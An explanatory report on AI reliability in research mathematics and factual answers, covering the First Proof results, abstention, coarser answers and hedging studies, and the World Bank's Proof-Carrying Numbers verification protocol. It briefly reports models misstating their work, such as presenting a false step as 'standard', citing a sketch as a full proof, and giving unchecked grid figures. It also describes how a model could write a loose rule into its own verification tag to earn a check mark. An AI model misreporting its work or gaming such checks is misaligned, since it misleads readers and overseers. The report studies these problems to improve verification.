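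Problem 5 was to define a "slice filtration", a way of sorting certain objects in topology into levels, and then prove a theorem about it. Experts found the wording ambiguous. Agent A used the modern meaning of the term, and the experts accepted its proof. Agent B used an older meaning, so they classified its answer as a misinterpretation and didn't check the proof, which may be a correct proof of a different theorem. Calling this an error is a little harsh when the question was unclear, but a mathematician who wanted the modern version would still have received an answer to a different question.

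The experts' verdicts also changed. Before the deadline, three of them had approved agent A's proof of Problem 8 after a quick look, but closer reading showed gaps. The researchers had guessed that agent B's proof of Problem 7 was wrong, but later found it was correct.

### How much six correct proofs can show

Aletheia's coverage was 60%, and its selective risk was zero if the majority verdicts are right. But with only six proofs, the true error rate could be as high as 39%, by the same calculation as for a calibration set. This upper limit is higher for the individual agents, and for the combined result if the dissenters on Problem 8 were right.

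| What is counted | Wrong proofs out of 6 | Highest error rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred proofs | 0 | 39% |
| Preferred proofs, with Problem 8 counted as wrong | 1 | 58% |
| Agent B alone | 1 | 58% |
| Agent A alone | 2 | 73% |

Certifying an error rate of at most 10% would require 29 answers, all correct. If Aletheia answers 60% of the problems it is given, it would need about 48 problems to produce that many, or nearly five rounds of First Proof.

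Google's other tests suggest that the error rate depends heavily on difficulty. On 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, Aletheia answered 29 with 98.3% accuracy. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with just over 82% accuracy on the ones it answered. That error rate of nearly 18% is probably a better guide to how one agent performs on advanced mathematics than the six preferred proofs.

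### OpenAI's ten attempts

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. The abstract of its *First Proof?* (2026) calls them "solution attempts" without ranking them. A week later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five, for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, as having "a high chance of being correct".

That list originally included Problem 2, but OpenAI removed it after reading the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Paul Nelson, who set the problem, had found that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, in a trial run, presented a false step as a "standard" result about objects called Howe vectors. OpenAI's proof also relies on a construction with Howe vectors, described as "familiar". Such words encourage readers to skip a step, so they can make the step seem reliable even when nobody has checked it.

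People had a larger role in OpenAI's entry than in Google's. OpenAI used a model still in training, and staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to clarify some proofs after experts gave feedback, and had it exchange drafts with ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

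*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts about five correct proofs for OpenAI and six for Aletheia. OpenAI's original list of six, with one known error, was about as reliable as agent B's output. But that list depended on human judgment, and a reader with only the ten attempts would have needed to check them all. However, OpenAI probably solved Problems 4 and 6, for which Aletheia offered no solution.

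### 700 problems from Paul Erdős

Aletheia had been much less reliable two months earlier. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an earlier version on 700 problems that the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and that an online database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer offered | 488 |
| Fundamentally flawed answer | 137 |
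| Valid answer, but not to the intended problem | 50 |
| Valid answer to the intended problem | 13 |
| Answer too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers people could grade, 68.5% were flawed, and only 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the question Erdős probably meant. Five of the 13 found solutions already in the literature, and three rediscovered known results. The other five seemed to be new, though three solved only part of a problem.

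If every answer the filter withheld was wrong, it withheld answers to 78% of the 625 problems for which Aletheia had no valid proof. But valid proofs were so rare that the flawed ones it let through outnumbered them by more than two to one. First Proof was easier for a filter because every question had a known proof of moderate length. Feng and colleagues credit the better results in February to improvements in the agent and its underlying models, but the choice of problems probably helped too.

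A checker that looked only at whether each step followed from the last would have approved all 50 of the valid answers to the wrong problem. Some problem statements were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own writing, which made them too easy. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one, because nobody had given it the database's conventions. As with Problem 5, the answer might have been more useful if it had begun by stating which meaning it used.

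### The cost of withholding partly right work

The case for withholding doubtful proofs is that experts have little time to check them. In their First Proof report, Feng and colleagues call reliability the main bottleneck in using AI for research mathematics. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solved problems in return for greater accuracy, but cite no survey. On the Erdős problems, people had to grade about 15 of Aletheia's answers for each useful one. They would have had to grade about 54 if Aletheia had answered every problem and none of the extra answers had been useful.

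The drawback of returning only "No solution found" is that an expert never sees the failed proof, which can contain most of a good one. Before First Proof opened, Abouzaid and colleagues tried the questions on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and several of the failures would have been useful to an expert. In the best attempt at Problem 2, ChatGPT reduced the question to the same key step as the human proof, then failed at that step. On Problem 8, the best two attempts handled the area around each corner of a surface correctly but made mistakes in joining those areas together. Abouzaid judged that the errors could be repaired with a lot of calculation.

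An expert can use partial work safely only if it is marked as partial. Gemini presented its attempt at Problem 6 as a proof, but the ending was vague, and Daniel Spielman, who set the problem, thought the approach probably couldn't succeed. On Problem 1, ChatGPT cited a short sketch from Martin Hairer's homepage as if it contained a detailed proof. Hairer had set the problem, so he recognized the sketch immediately, but another reader might have trusted the citation.

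ChatGPT did better on Problem 6, which asks whether some positive constant works for every network of a certain kind. It reported that it couldn't answer the question, but proved that such a constant, if it exists, is at most 1/2. This gave the reader an exact result without presenting it as a full solution. Aletheia could do something similar by returning its best failed attempt, marked as unproved, along with the Verifier's objections. That would preserve useful ideas, but experts would again have to decide which failed attempts were worth reading.

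### Public models in the second round

The organizers announced the results of a stricter second round in June 2026. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built around publicly available models (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Aletheia could not take part because it wasn't public. The organizers ran the systems themselves, and 30 mathematicians judged the answers (Castelvecchi, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, 2026).

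The best system, from a project led by a team at ETH Zurich, solved six of ten new problems. It had ChatGPT write answers and a group of three chatbots check or improve them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without added checking came third. Princeton's system, which used mainly Gemini, came last even though it was also built to check its answers with a model, so adding a checker doesn't guarantee a better result.

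All four systems failed to solve the same three problems. ETH's preliminary analysis found that some attempts lacked a crucial idea, while others had the right approach but failed on the details. The judges' grades could reflect this difference. They marked each answer as flawless, publishable with minor revisions, publishable with major revisions, or rejected. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that for the two middle grades, they also recorded whether the fault was in the mathematics or the citations. Such a grade is more useful to a mathematician than "No solution found", but human experts had to provide it.

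## Giving a less precise answer: ranges, coarser facts and hedging words

When an AI system can't vouch for an exact answer, it can often give a less precise one that is much more likely to be right, as people do when they round a number or name a year instead of a day. This helps readers only if they recognize the answer as approximate. With numbers they often do, because speakers conventionally use round figures for approximate values and sharp figures for exact ones.

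### Round numbers

Someone who hears that a town has 4,800 residents will probably allow for a few dozen more or fewer, but if the figure is 4,812, they will assume it is an exact count.

The linguist Peter Lasersohn described this looseness in *Pragmatic Halos* (1999). If Mary arrived a few seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false, but nobody would object to it. Lasersohn proposed that an expression has a "halo" of meanings that differ from the literal one only in ways that don't matter in the conversation. "Exactly" shrinks the halo, so "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock" allows much less error. "About" widens the range of times the sentence allows.

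Manfred Krifka's *Approximate Interpretation of Number Words* (2007) explains why listeners interpret round numbers loosely. Speakers prefer short, simple expressions when they don't need precision, and few quantities are exactly round, so a listener can reasonably take a round number as an approximation. A speaker would have little reason to use a longer number such as 4,812 unless they meant it exactly. Which numbers count as round depends on the scale. "45 minutes" sounds approximate, unlike "47 minutes", because it is three quarters of an hour.

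A language model can break the convention that round numbers are approximate and unrounded ones are exact in two ways. It can guess 4,812, and the reader will assume the number came from a count. It can also calculate 64 × 75 = 4,800, and the reader may take the exact product for an estimate. Writing "exactly 4,800" fixes the second problem, but a model can also put "exactly" in front of a guess.

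### A birth date at four levels of detail

Suppose a model's best guess for a person's birth date is 3 October 1962. It assigns a probability of 55% to the full date, 70% to the month and year, 92% to the year and 99% to the decade. These probabilities can't fall as the answer gets coarser, because anyone born on 3 October 1962 was also born in 1962. If the developer wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right, the model should answer "1962", the most detailed answer that meets that threshold.

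A system that can only give the full date or abstain would abstain, since 55% is far below the threshold. The reader would learn nothing, even though the model could probably have given the correct year.

Giving the full date with "55%" attached is also honest, but the reader can't tell from it how reliable the year is. The date is wrong in 45 of every hundred cases, and in 37 of those 45 the year is still right. "1962, possibly 3 October" is a fuller answer because it states the year plainly and offers the day and month as a guess.

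Fixed levels of precision such as month, year and decade don't always match a model's uncertainty. If 1959 and 1960 seem about equally likely, neither "the 1950s" nor "the 1960s" has much more than a 50% chance of being right, but "1959 or 1960" may be nearly certain.

### GRANOLA QA

Most tests of factual knowledge would give "1962" no credit if the answer key had the full date. But if they gave one point for any correct answer, however coarse, "the 1960s" would be more likely to earn the point than "1962", and "the 20th century" would be more likely to earn it than either.

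*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the idea of scoring a model's answers at several levels of detail. Its test, GRANOLA QA, lists the right answers to each question from most to least specific. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. It also gets an informativeness score of e^(−λ(i−1)), where i is its position on the list and λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers get coarser. The first answer on the list therefore scores 1. Wrong answers and "I don't know" score 0.

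The best level of detail depends on λ. The table applies the formula to the birth date, assuming that an answer with any wrong detail scores zero.

| Answer | Probability right | Expected score, λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1962 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** |
| October 1962 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 1962 | 92% | 0.83 | **0.62** | 0.34 |
| The 1960s | 99% | **0.85** | 0.54 | 0.22 |

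The right value of λ depends on the user. A genealogist might want the best guess at the full date, while someone writing about a generation needs only the decade. The informativeness score also never makes abstaining worthwhile, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". The researchers therefore report accuracy separately, on only the questions the model answers.

One dataset contains 12,452 questions, mostly about people, places and organizations, with known answers and coarser versions written by Google's PaLM 2 model. All 358 answers checked by hand were factually correct, but some were too vague to be useful. For example, one answer to a question about which music label represents a singer was "a music label".

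Models rarely gave the coarser answers on their own. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, it gave 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 on different attempts. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. Across the test, accepting coarser answers raised the accuracy of ordinary responses by only about 5 percentage points, because the models had usually given a specific detail.

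The researchers' remedy, DRAG, collects several answers to the same question and uses a model to find what they have in common. For Bils, the answers have "1958" in common. If the answers share nothing meaningful, the system replies "I don't know".

With the medium-sized version of PaLM 2, DRAG and instructions that allowed the model to abstain each cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. The model declined about 20% of the questions when allowed to abstain, compared with 7% under DRAG, which gave a correct coarse answer to another 20%. But under DRAG, fully detailed correct answers fell from about 45% to about 37% (calculated by subtraction), so it seems to have replaced some of them with coarser answers.

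DRAG's accuracy held up even on obscure subjects, where the accuracy of detailed answers fell steeply. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that models have coarse knowledge of rare subjects. They also note that coarse answers are easier to guess, which weakens this argument. A model could answer "Russia" just because a person's name sounds Russian, so a correct coarse answer is weak evidence that the model knows anything about the person.

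### Claims as sets of possible answers

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) replaces the fixed list of levels with sets. It treats a claim as the set of situations in which the claim would be true. "Born in 1962" is true in fewer situations than "born in the 1960s", so it is more informative and more likely to be wrong. "I don't know" is the least informative answer because it rules out no situations.

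To find how vague a claim needs to be, the researchers asked a model the same question 100 times. A second model grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "NYC" and "New York City", and a program counted the answers in each group. Starting with the most common answer, the program added the answers closest in meaning until the set covered a required number of the 100 samples. GPT-4o then wrote a claim that fitted every answer in the set and, as far as possible, none outside it.

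Suppose that 40 of 100 sampled answers give a birth year of 1962, 25 give 1963, 15 give 1961, 12 give 1965 and 8 give 1942.

| Samples to cover | Answers in the set | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1962 | Born in 1962 |
| 80 | 1961, 1962, 1963 | Born between 1961 and 1963 |
| 90 | 1961, 1962, 1963, 1965 | Born between 1961 and 1965 |
| 100 | All five | Born between 1942 and 1965 |

The program adds the closest answers first, not the most frequent ones, because scattered answers are hard to describe. In the researchers' example, if a model usually dates Brexit to 2020, the program should add 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often. The last row of the table shows that a few stray answers can still make the range far wider.

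When writing the claim, GPT-4o tended to ignore false answers in the set, so the researchers presented the set as the beliefs of a person who might be mistaken and told GPT-4o not to correct them. One of the researchers checked about 50 of the resulting claims by hand. The claims covered 91% of the answers they were meant to cover, but 19% of the answers they covered should have been excluded.

A model can repeat the same mistake across samples, so a claim that covers 80 of the 100 samples isn't necessarily 80% likely to be right. The researchers therefore used a calibration set to choose how many samples a claim must cover, which gives the same kind of statistical guarantee as calibration gives for withholding answers.

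### The trade of specificity for accuracy

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B, a small model. One of the test sets, SimpleQA, contains short factual questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. The larger GPT-4o gets only 38.2% of them right. Once rewritten to be vaguer, Llama's answers were right more often than GPT-4o's precise ones.

One question was where the singer Pepi Litman was born. Llama's most common answer was Kyiv, which is wrong. When the answer had to cover more of Llama's samples, it became "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", also wrong, and then a similar center anywhere in Ukraine, which is right. The answer became correct only when it was vague enough to include places that weren't Llama's most likely answers.

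The method was also much more accurate than abstention on SimpleQA. To compare the two, the researchers matched the percentage of questions that one system declined with the percentage of samples that the other system's claims covered. This is reasonable, but the two systems gave different amounts of information. A vague answer is easier to get right than a specific one, so the higher accuracy doesn't show which system is more useful.

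Jiang and colleagues also had to change SimpleQA's grading instructions, because the originals would have rejected vague answers. Under the new instructions, a grader accepts "Somebody wrote it" as an answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*, and "Something" when the right answer is "Lion". A system scored only on accuracy could therefore do well by giving empty answers.

For this reason they also measured informativeness, using a program that estimates how hard each claim is to predict from the question alone. "Born in 1962" therefore scores higher than "born on some date". Informativeness fell steadily as the claims covered more samples, so the developer could choose a balance between informativeness and coverage. When they simply asked Llama to make its claims vaguer, it quickly produced claims with little content.

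### Training a model to rewrite claims

Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to do the rewriting in one step. Each of the 3,770 training examples contained a claim, a required level of confidence and a version of the claim vague enough for that level. They instructed the model to make a claim less specific until it "would guess", was "somewhat confident" or was "confident" that the claim was true.

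In a further test, the trained model rewrote claims from biographies written by a language model. Its rewrites were more accurate than the originals, and it followed the requested confidence level more closely than an untrained Llama did. It also changed some claims much more than others, which suggests it had learned something about which claims were doubtful. The published examples show mixed results.

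| Original claim | "Would guess" | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | Unchanged | Unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | Unchanged | He died between the 1960s and 2000 | The date is uncertain or not specifically known |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals | Unchanged | Any positive integer from 0 to 143 | A positive integer |
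| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954 | The 12th of a month in 1954 | Any of a wide range of dates, or unsure | There is no available information about his birthdate |

The village of Kadegaon is a good case because even the last version helps someone who wants to know roughly where it is. The cricketer's total is useless by the second rewrite, since everyone already knows he played a whole number of matches. The first rewrite of Whitnall's birthdate drops the month but keeps the day, which hardly anyone would want.

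The last version of Whitnall's birthdate, "There is no available information," is worse than a vague answer because it makes a new claim about public records, which may well be false. The model was supposed to make its answer less precise, but instead it presented its own lack of knowledge as a lack of available information. A reader who believed it would stop looking for the date.

### "Probably 4,812" and "about 4,800"

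Ranges and coarser facts adjust the precision of an answer to keep confidence at a chosen level. Hedging words such as "probably" leave the answer as it is and lower the confidence. The right choice depends on where the truth is likely to be if the best guess is wrong.

Suppose a clerk asks an AI model how many items are in a warehouse. In one case, the model has found two conflicting records, and it assigns a 60% probability to 4,812 being correct and a 40% probability to 2,148. In the other, it has estimated from a photograph that the number is from 4,750 to 4,850, with every number in that range equally likely.

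| | Two conflicting records | Estimate from a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the number is exactly 4,812 | 60% | 1% |
| Chance that it is within 50 of 4,800 | 60% | 100% |
| Suitable answer | "Probably 4,812, otherwise 2,148" | "About 4,800" |

Rounding the first answer to "about 4,800" would lose precision without making it more likely to be right, because the alternative is thousands away. Writing "probably 4,812" in the second case would be false, since the number is almost certainly something else. If both the figure and the photograph are uncertain, the model can write "probably about 4,800".

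Hedged claims and vague claims are easy to merge because both sound cautious. Jiang and colleagues deliberately treat them alike in their theory, as ways of allowing for more possible answers. This is elegant, but "a coastal city" narrows down the possible cities, while "possibly Los Angeles" doesn't tell the reader which other cities are possible.

Graders also often merge vague answers with hedged ones, or ignore one of them. Under Jiang and colleagues' instructions, a vague answer passes if it is consistent with the truth, but a wrong name fails however much the model hedges. This rule is sensible for scoring vague answers, but it gives a model no credit for correctly doubting a precise one. When graders use similarity of meaning instead, correct coarse answers can score little better than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues found that a common similarity measure gave correct coarse answers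 an average score of 0.28 and wrong answers 0.26, so grading this way would give a system little incentive to round.

### Whether hedging words track internal confidence

A model's hedging words are useful only if it uses them consistently, but they don't have to mean what people usually mean by them. For example, if a model always used "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, a developer who knew this could translate the word for readers.

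Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and measured the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged the confidences for each hedging phrase. If a model used "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the phrase had an average confidence of 0.8 on that set of questions.

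They checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again, first on similar questions and then on a different set. They also measured how closely each model's rankings of its phrases matched between sets, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Average error, similar questions | Average error, different questions | Agreement in ranking | Agreement without unhedged sentences |
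|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The phrases kept their meaning fairly well on similar questions but much less well on different ones, where GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. If its "probably" meant 80% confidence on one set of questions, a reader who assumed the same on a different set could easily be off by 26 percentage points.

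Part of the reason is that a phrase's meaning shifts with the difficulty of the question. For several models, including GPT-5, the same phrase tended to go with higher confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" meant something stronger in an answer to an easy question than in an answer to a hard one.

In the ranking results, most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order, but much of that agreement came from treating the absence of a hedge as another phrase. When that category was left out, agreement fell sharply for four of the five models in the table. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether one of these models hedged at all than from whether it chose "perhaps" or "likely".

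Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, at 0.08 on similar questions and 0.12 on different ones. But its phrases all went with nearly the same confidence, which made the confidence behind each one easy to predict. Their spread was only 8% of their average. When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, the phrases became even harder to tell apart in all four.

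The study's results might not hold for longer answers, because the researchers told the models to keep answers short and use at most one hedge per sentence. They also counted expressions of both ambiguity and caution as hedges, a definition broad enough to cover "roughly" as well as "probably". A model that correctly used "roughly" to signal a wide tolerance might be highly confident in the sentence, so the study's averages can't show whether it used the word well.

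### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

Developers also publish rules about how their models should express doubt. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) asked models to be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions" and to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. It said that deliberately leaving out information that would materially change a user's understanding was a form of lying, though a developer or user could override the rule with explicit instructions.

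That list includes confidence but not precision. A model could satisfy the rule by giving the full birth date with "55%" attached or by answering "1962", so the rule doesn't help it choose between them. The rule does exclude giving the full date with no sign of doubt.

One sample answer in the same document gives the distance from the Earth to the Sun as "about 150 million kilometers". Scientists know the distance far more precisely, so the rounding reflects what a casual reader needs. A reader who sees a round figure from a model therefore can't tell whether the model lacked a more precise one or left out the extra digits.

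According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI later added a section to the Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026. In October it reorganized the Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The update also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

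OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way. Its products also have to be pleasant to use, and caveats can make them less so. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it advertised fewer unnecessary caveats, citing user feedback. ChatGPT has a general notice that important facts should be checked, but the notice doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it can't identify the doubtful figures. The tooltip on Excel's COPILOT function has the same limitation. Coarser answers can be both honest and easy to read, which avoids some of this conflict. "1962" is shorter than "3 October 1962, though I'm not certain of the exact date", and it is more likely to be right than the full date.

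## Proof-Carrying Numbers: checking figures before they are shown

Rounded figures and hedging words come from the language model itself, so the reader has to trust it to use them well. In September 2025, Aivin Solatorio, a program manager in the World Bank's data group, proposed Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN), a protocol in which a separate program compares the model's figures with official data before the reader sees them. The model can write any figure, but only the program can mark it as verified.

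PCN is designed for cases where a model fetches the right figure and then writes a different one. *DataSTORM* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes reports from large databases, suggests this is not rare. One of the researchers checked 50 of the system's figures by hand against the tables they cited. Forty-three matched, five did not, and two were unclear.

An average like this doesn't much help a policymaker or journalist who needs one particular number, as Solatorio argues in the World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*. He adds that citations don't solve the problem, because a model can link to a real source and still misstate its number.

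### From the database to the screen

In a sample conversation, a user asks for the Philippines' GDP growth in 2024. The model requests the figure from a data server, which returns 5.69201612823412% with an identifier, 0328. In PCN, this record is a claim. The model receives the claim, and the chatbot's software also copies it directly from the server's reply, so the model can't alter the stored copy.

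The model is instructed to tag each number from the data with its claim's identifier. For example, it writes that growth was 5.69% and tags the figure with 0328. A verifier program then looks up claim 0328 and compares its value with the model's figure. The rule for this claim requires an exact match, and 5.69 differs from the stored value, so the user sees a warning mark beside it.

A figure can end up with one of three labels:

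| Label | When a figure gets it | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | It has a tag, and it matches the stored claim under the rule | A check mark |
| Flagged | It has a tag, but it breaks the rule or the claim doesn't exist | A warning mark |
| Bare | It has no tag, so the verifier has nothing to compare it with | No mark |

### Four rules for a match

PCN doesn't have to require every digit to match. In the table below, v is the number in the answer and c is the number in the stored claim.

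| Rule | Condition | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v = c | "5.7" for 5.7 |
| Rounded to d decimal places | v = round(c, d) | "5.69" for 5.69201612823412, with d = 2 |
| Alias, where a word or letter stands for a multiplier s | v × s = c | "12 thousand" or "12K" for 12,000, with s = 1,000 |
| Tolerance t with a qualifier | v and c differ by at most t, and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 6" for 5.7, with t = 0.5 |

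The last rule tests an approximate answer in the usual way, except that it compares the answer with the stored number instead of the true value. It also requires the model to mark the figure as approximate for the reader.

The exact rule can encourage false precision. Nobody can measure an economy's growth to 14 decimal places, yet the rule accepts 5.69201612823412 and rejects 5.69. PCN's sample instructions for models give the Philippines' 2020 GDP as 361,751,145,451.597 dollars, which is precise to a tenth of a cent. An exact match shows that the model copied the record, but the record is an estimate.

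To compare the rules, suppose the database holds 5.7. The table shows the result under a strict policy and two looser ones, assuming the looser policies also accept an exact match.

| Figure in the answer | Exact match only | Within 0.5, if the text has a qualifier | Rounded to a whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7, tagged | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| 6, tagged | Flagged | Flagged | Verified |
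| "About 6", tagged | Flagged | Verified | Verified |
| 5.7, untagged | Bare | Bare | Bare |

Under the rounding policy, a plain "6" gets the same check mark as "5.7". Rounding to a whole number allows an error of up to half a percentage point, the same as the tolerance policy in this example, but it doesn't require the word "about". Some readers will still treat a round number as approximate, but others could reasonably conclude that growth was exactly 6%, because a check mark suggests that somebody has confirmed the number. If the government had promised growth of at least 6%, these readers would think it had kept its promise.

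The World Bank's display software partly addresses this. Readers can see the source's value and the rule by moving the pointer over the mark, according to the instructions reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/ui*. This helps only readers who check, and a printed page or screenshot would usually show just the mark.

A separate mark for approximate matches would be clearer. One small tool for checking economic statistics, listed on the software directory Glama, returns "match", "close", "mismatch" or "cannot verify". It also tests for common mistakes, such as the wrong year or millions in place of billions. However, a model that calls this tool receives the verdict itself and could leave it out of the answer. PCN avoids this because the display software adds the mark.

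### Who chooses the rule

The value of a check mark depends on who sets the rule behind it, and the World Bank's descriptions differ on who that is. In Solatorio's article, the rule comes with the data, so a statistics office could decide how much rounding to allow. In the World Bank's *The problem PCN addresses*, on the project's website, the chatbot's developer sets the rule and could choose one for "about 3%" and another for "3.0%".

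The display software allows a third arrangement, in which the model writes the rule into its own tag, for example by specifying rounding to two decimal places or a tolerance. If a developer uses whatever rule the tag contains, a model that outputs 9 instead of 5.7 could write "about 9" with a tolerance of 5 and get a check mark. The software would still issue the mark, but under a rule too loose to catch the error. Developers can prevent this by ignoring any rule that comes from the model.

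Even when a person sets the rule, each kind of statistic needs its own tolerance, because 0.5 is large for a growth rate in percent but negligible for GDP in dollars.

### What the mark guarantees

PCN's main guarantee, soundness, is that every figure marked as verified satisfies the declared rule for the claim in its tag. This holds because the display software adds the mark only after a successful comparison. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model being accurate, well calibrated or honest, so developers can switch models without weakening it.

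PCN also fails closed, meaning that an error leaves the figure unverified. If the model omits a tag, produces a nonexistent identifier or miscopies a digit, the figure gets no check mark.

*Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an AI agent that assesses new connections to a power grid. The agent had access to a reliable simulator, but one of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1, didn't always use it. When asked about the capacity at one point on the grid, it answered "approximately 127 MW" without running the simulator. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. The word "approximately" made the answer sound careful, although it was more than 30 times the limit. Under PCN, the figure would have appeared without a verification mark, because there was no simulator result to check it against.

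*Grid-Mind*'s own safeguards include a scanner that searches answers for figures that no simulator result supports. The researchers detected no ungrounded figures getting past the full set of safeguards on the prompts they tested. But the scanner recognizes only certain patterns, such as a number followed by "MW". If a model phrases a figure differently, the scanner may miss it, and the reader gets no warning. The reader also gets no warning about a figure that PCN misses, but can see that it lacks a check mark.

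Two other guarantees are more modest. PCN will verify any figure that the model tags properly and that satisfies the rule. Making a rule stricter can remove check marks but never add them.

A chatbot whose model never used tags would satisfy all these guarantees without verifying any numbers, so PCN's usefulness depends on how often models use them. In early experiments, models used the tags reasonably often after suitable instructions or a little extra training, but Solatorio has not published error rates. He has also left user tests to future work, including tests of how people respond to the marks. These tests are important because an unmarked figure is safe only if readers notice that the mark is missing.

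The guarantees also depend on the verifier having no bugs and the display working as intended. A model can still type an ordinary check mark after an untagged number. The software would not count the number as verified, but the reader might not see the difference. PCN's sample code removes old marks only from inside tags, so a careful developer would also remove or restyle any check marks the model types elsewhere.

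### Mistakes in verified figures

A check mark shows that a number agrees with a stored record. If the World Bank's figure is wrong, PCN will still mark a matching number as verified. Responsibility for the number then falls more clearly on whoever supplied the data, which could make some institutions reluctant to take part.

The model may also have fetched the wrong record. Someone who asks how fast average incomes grew might get growth in total GDP instead of GDP per person. *DataSTORM* scored this separately from copying errors, and rated the database query as answering the question for 47 of the 50 figures and as uncertain for the other three. Its manual check covered both the query and the number, whereas PCN checks only the number.

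PCN also does not check the words around a figure. In the sample conversation, the model wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, though nothing in the record it received described the figure as a projection. A looser rule would have put a check mark beside the number and left that wording in place. A more serious mistake could get through the same way. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and tagged the number with the Philippine claim, the digits would match and the number could get a check mark. Readers would have to look at the details behind the mark to see that the figure was for the Philippines.

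PCN has more trouble with figures calculated from several others. Suppose a country's growth was 5.5% one year and 5.7% the next, and both numbers are verified. The model would be right to add that growth rose by 0.2 percentage points, but no stored claim contains 0.2, so PCN can't verify the new figure and treats it the same as a guess. Unlike Scheme's inexact label, PCN's check mark doesn't spread automatically from a number to the results calculated from it.

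A later version of PCN could solve this by repeating the calculation from the stored claims. Alternatively, the data server could do the arithmetic instead of the model. The server described in the World Bank's *Data360 MCP* can already produce summary statistics, rank countries and compare them. But the ready-made PCN code for this server collects claims only from its basic data request, so a developer would have to add support for the other tools.

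### The World Bank's chatbot

The World Bank has published its PCN software in two programming languages, and a sample chat application, in the repository *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. Pkg Stats lists only 91 downloads for the package that displays the marks.

PCN is also an optional feature of the chatbot software described in the World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot*. The World Bank's own setup, Data360 Chat, answers questions about development statistics. The World Bank's user guide for it, *Data analysis (Data360)*, lists only two badges, Verified and Unverified. An Unverified badge is harder to overlook than a missing mark. But if it covers both flagged and bare figures, readers can't tell them apart. A flagged figure has failed a comparison, perhaps only because the model rounded it, while a bare one could be correct, wrong or invented.

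Figures can often go unverified because the chatbot treats a question as general knowledge and does not consult the data server, or because the server is unavailable. The guide suggests rephrasing the question to ask explicitly for official data. It also advises users to check the definitions of rates of change and other derived figures, and warns that PCN does not replace a legal or audit review.

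The introduction to the World Bank's chatbot describes a number with the Verified badge as having come from a tool's result, whereas the World Bank's *FAQ* describes the badge as showing whether the number aligns with one. The *FAQ*'s description is more accurate, because a model could attach the right tag to a figure it had remembered. That would do little harm to a reader who only wants the official figure.

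### Labels that the model chooses

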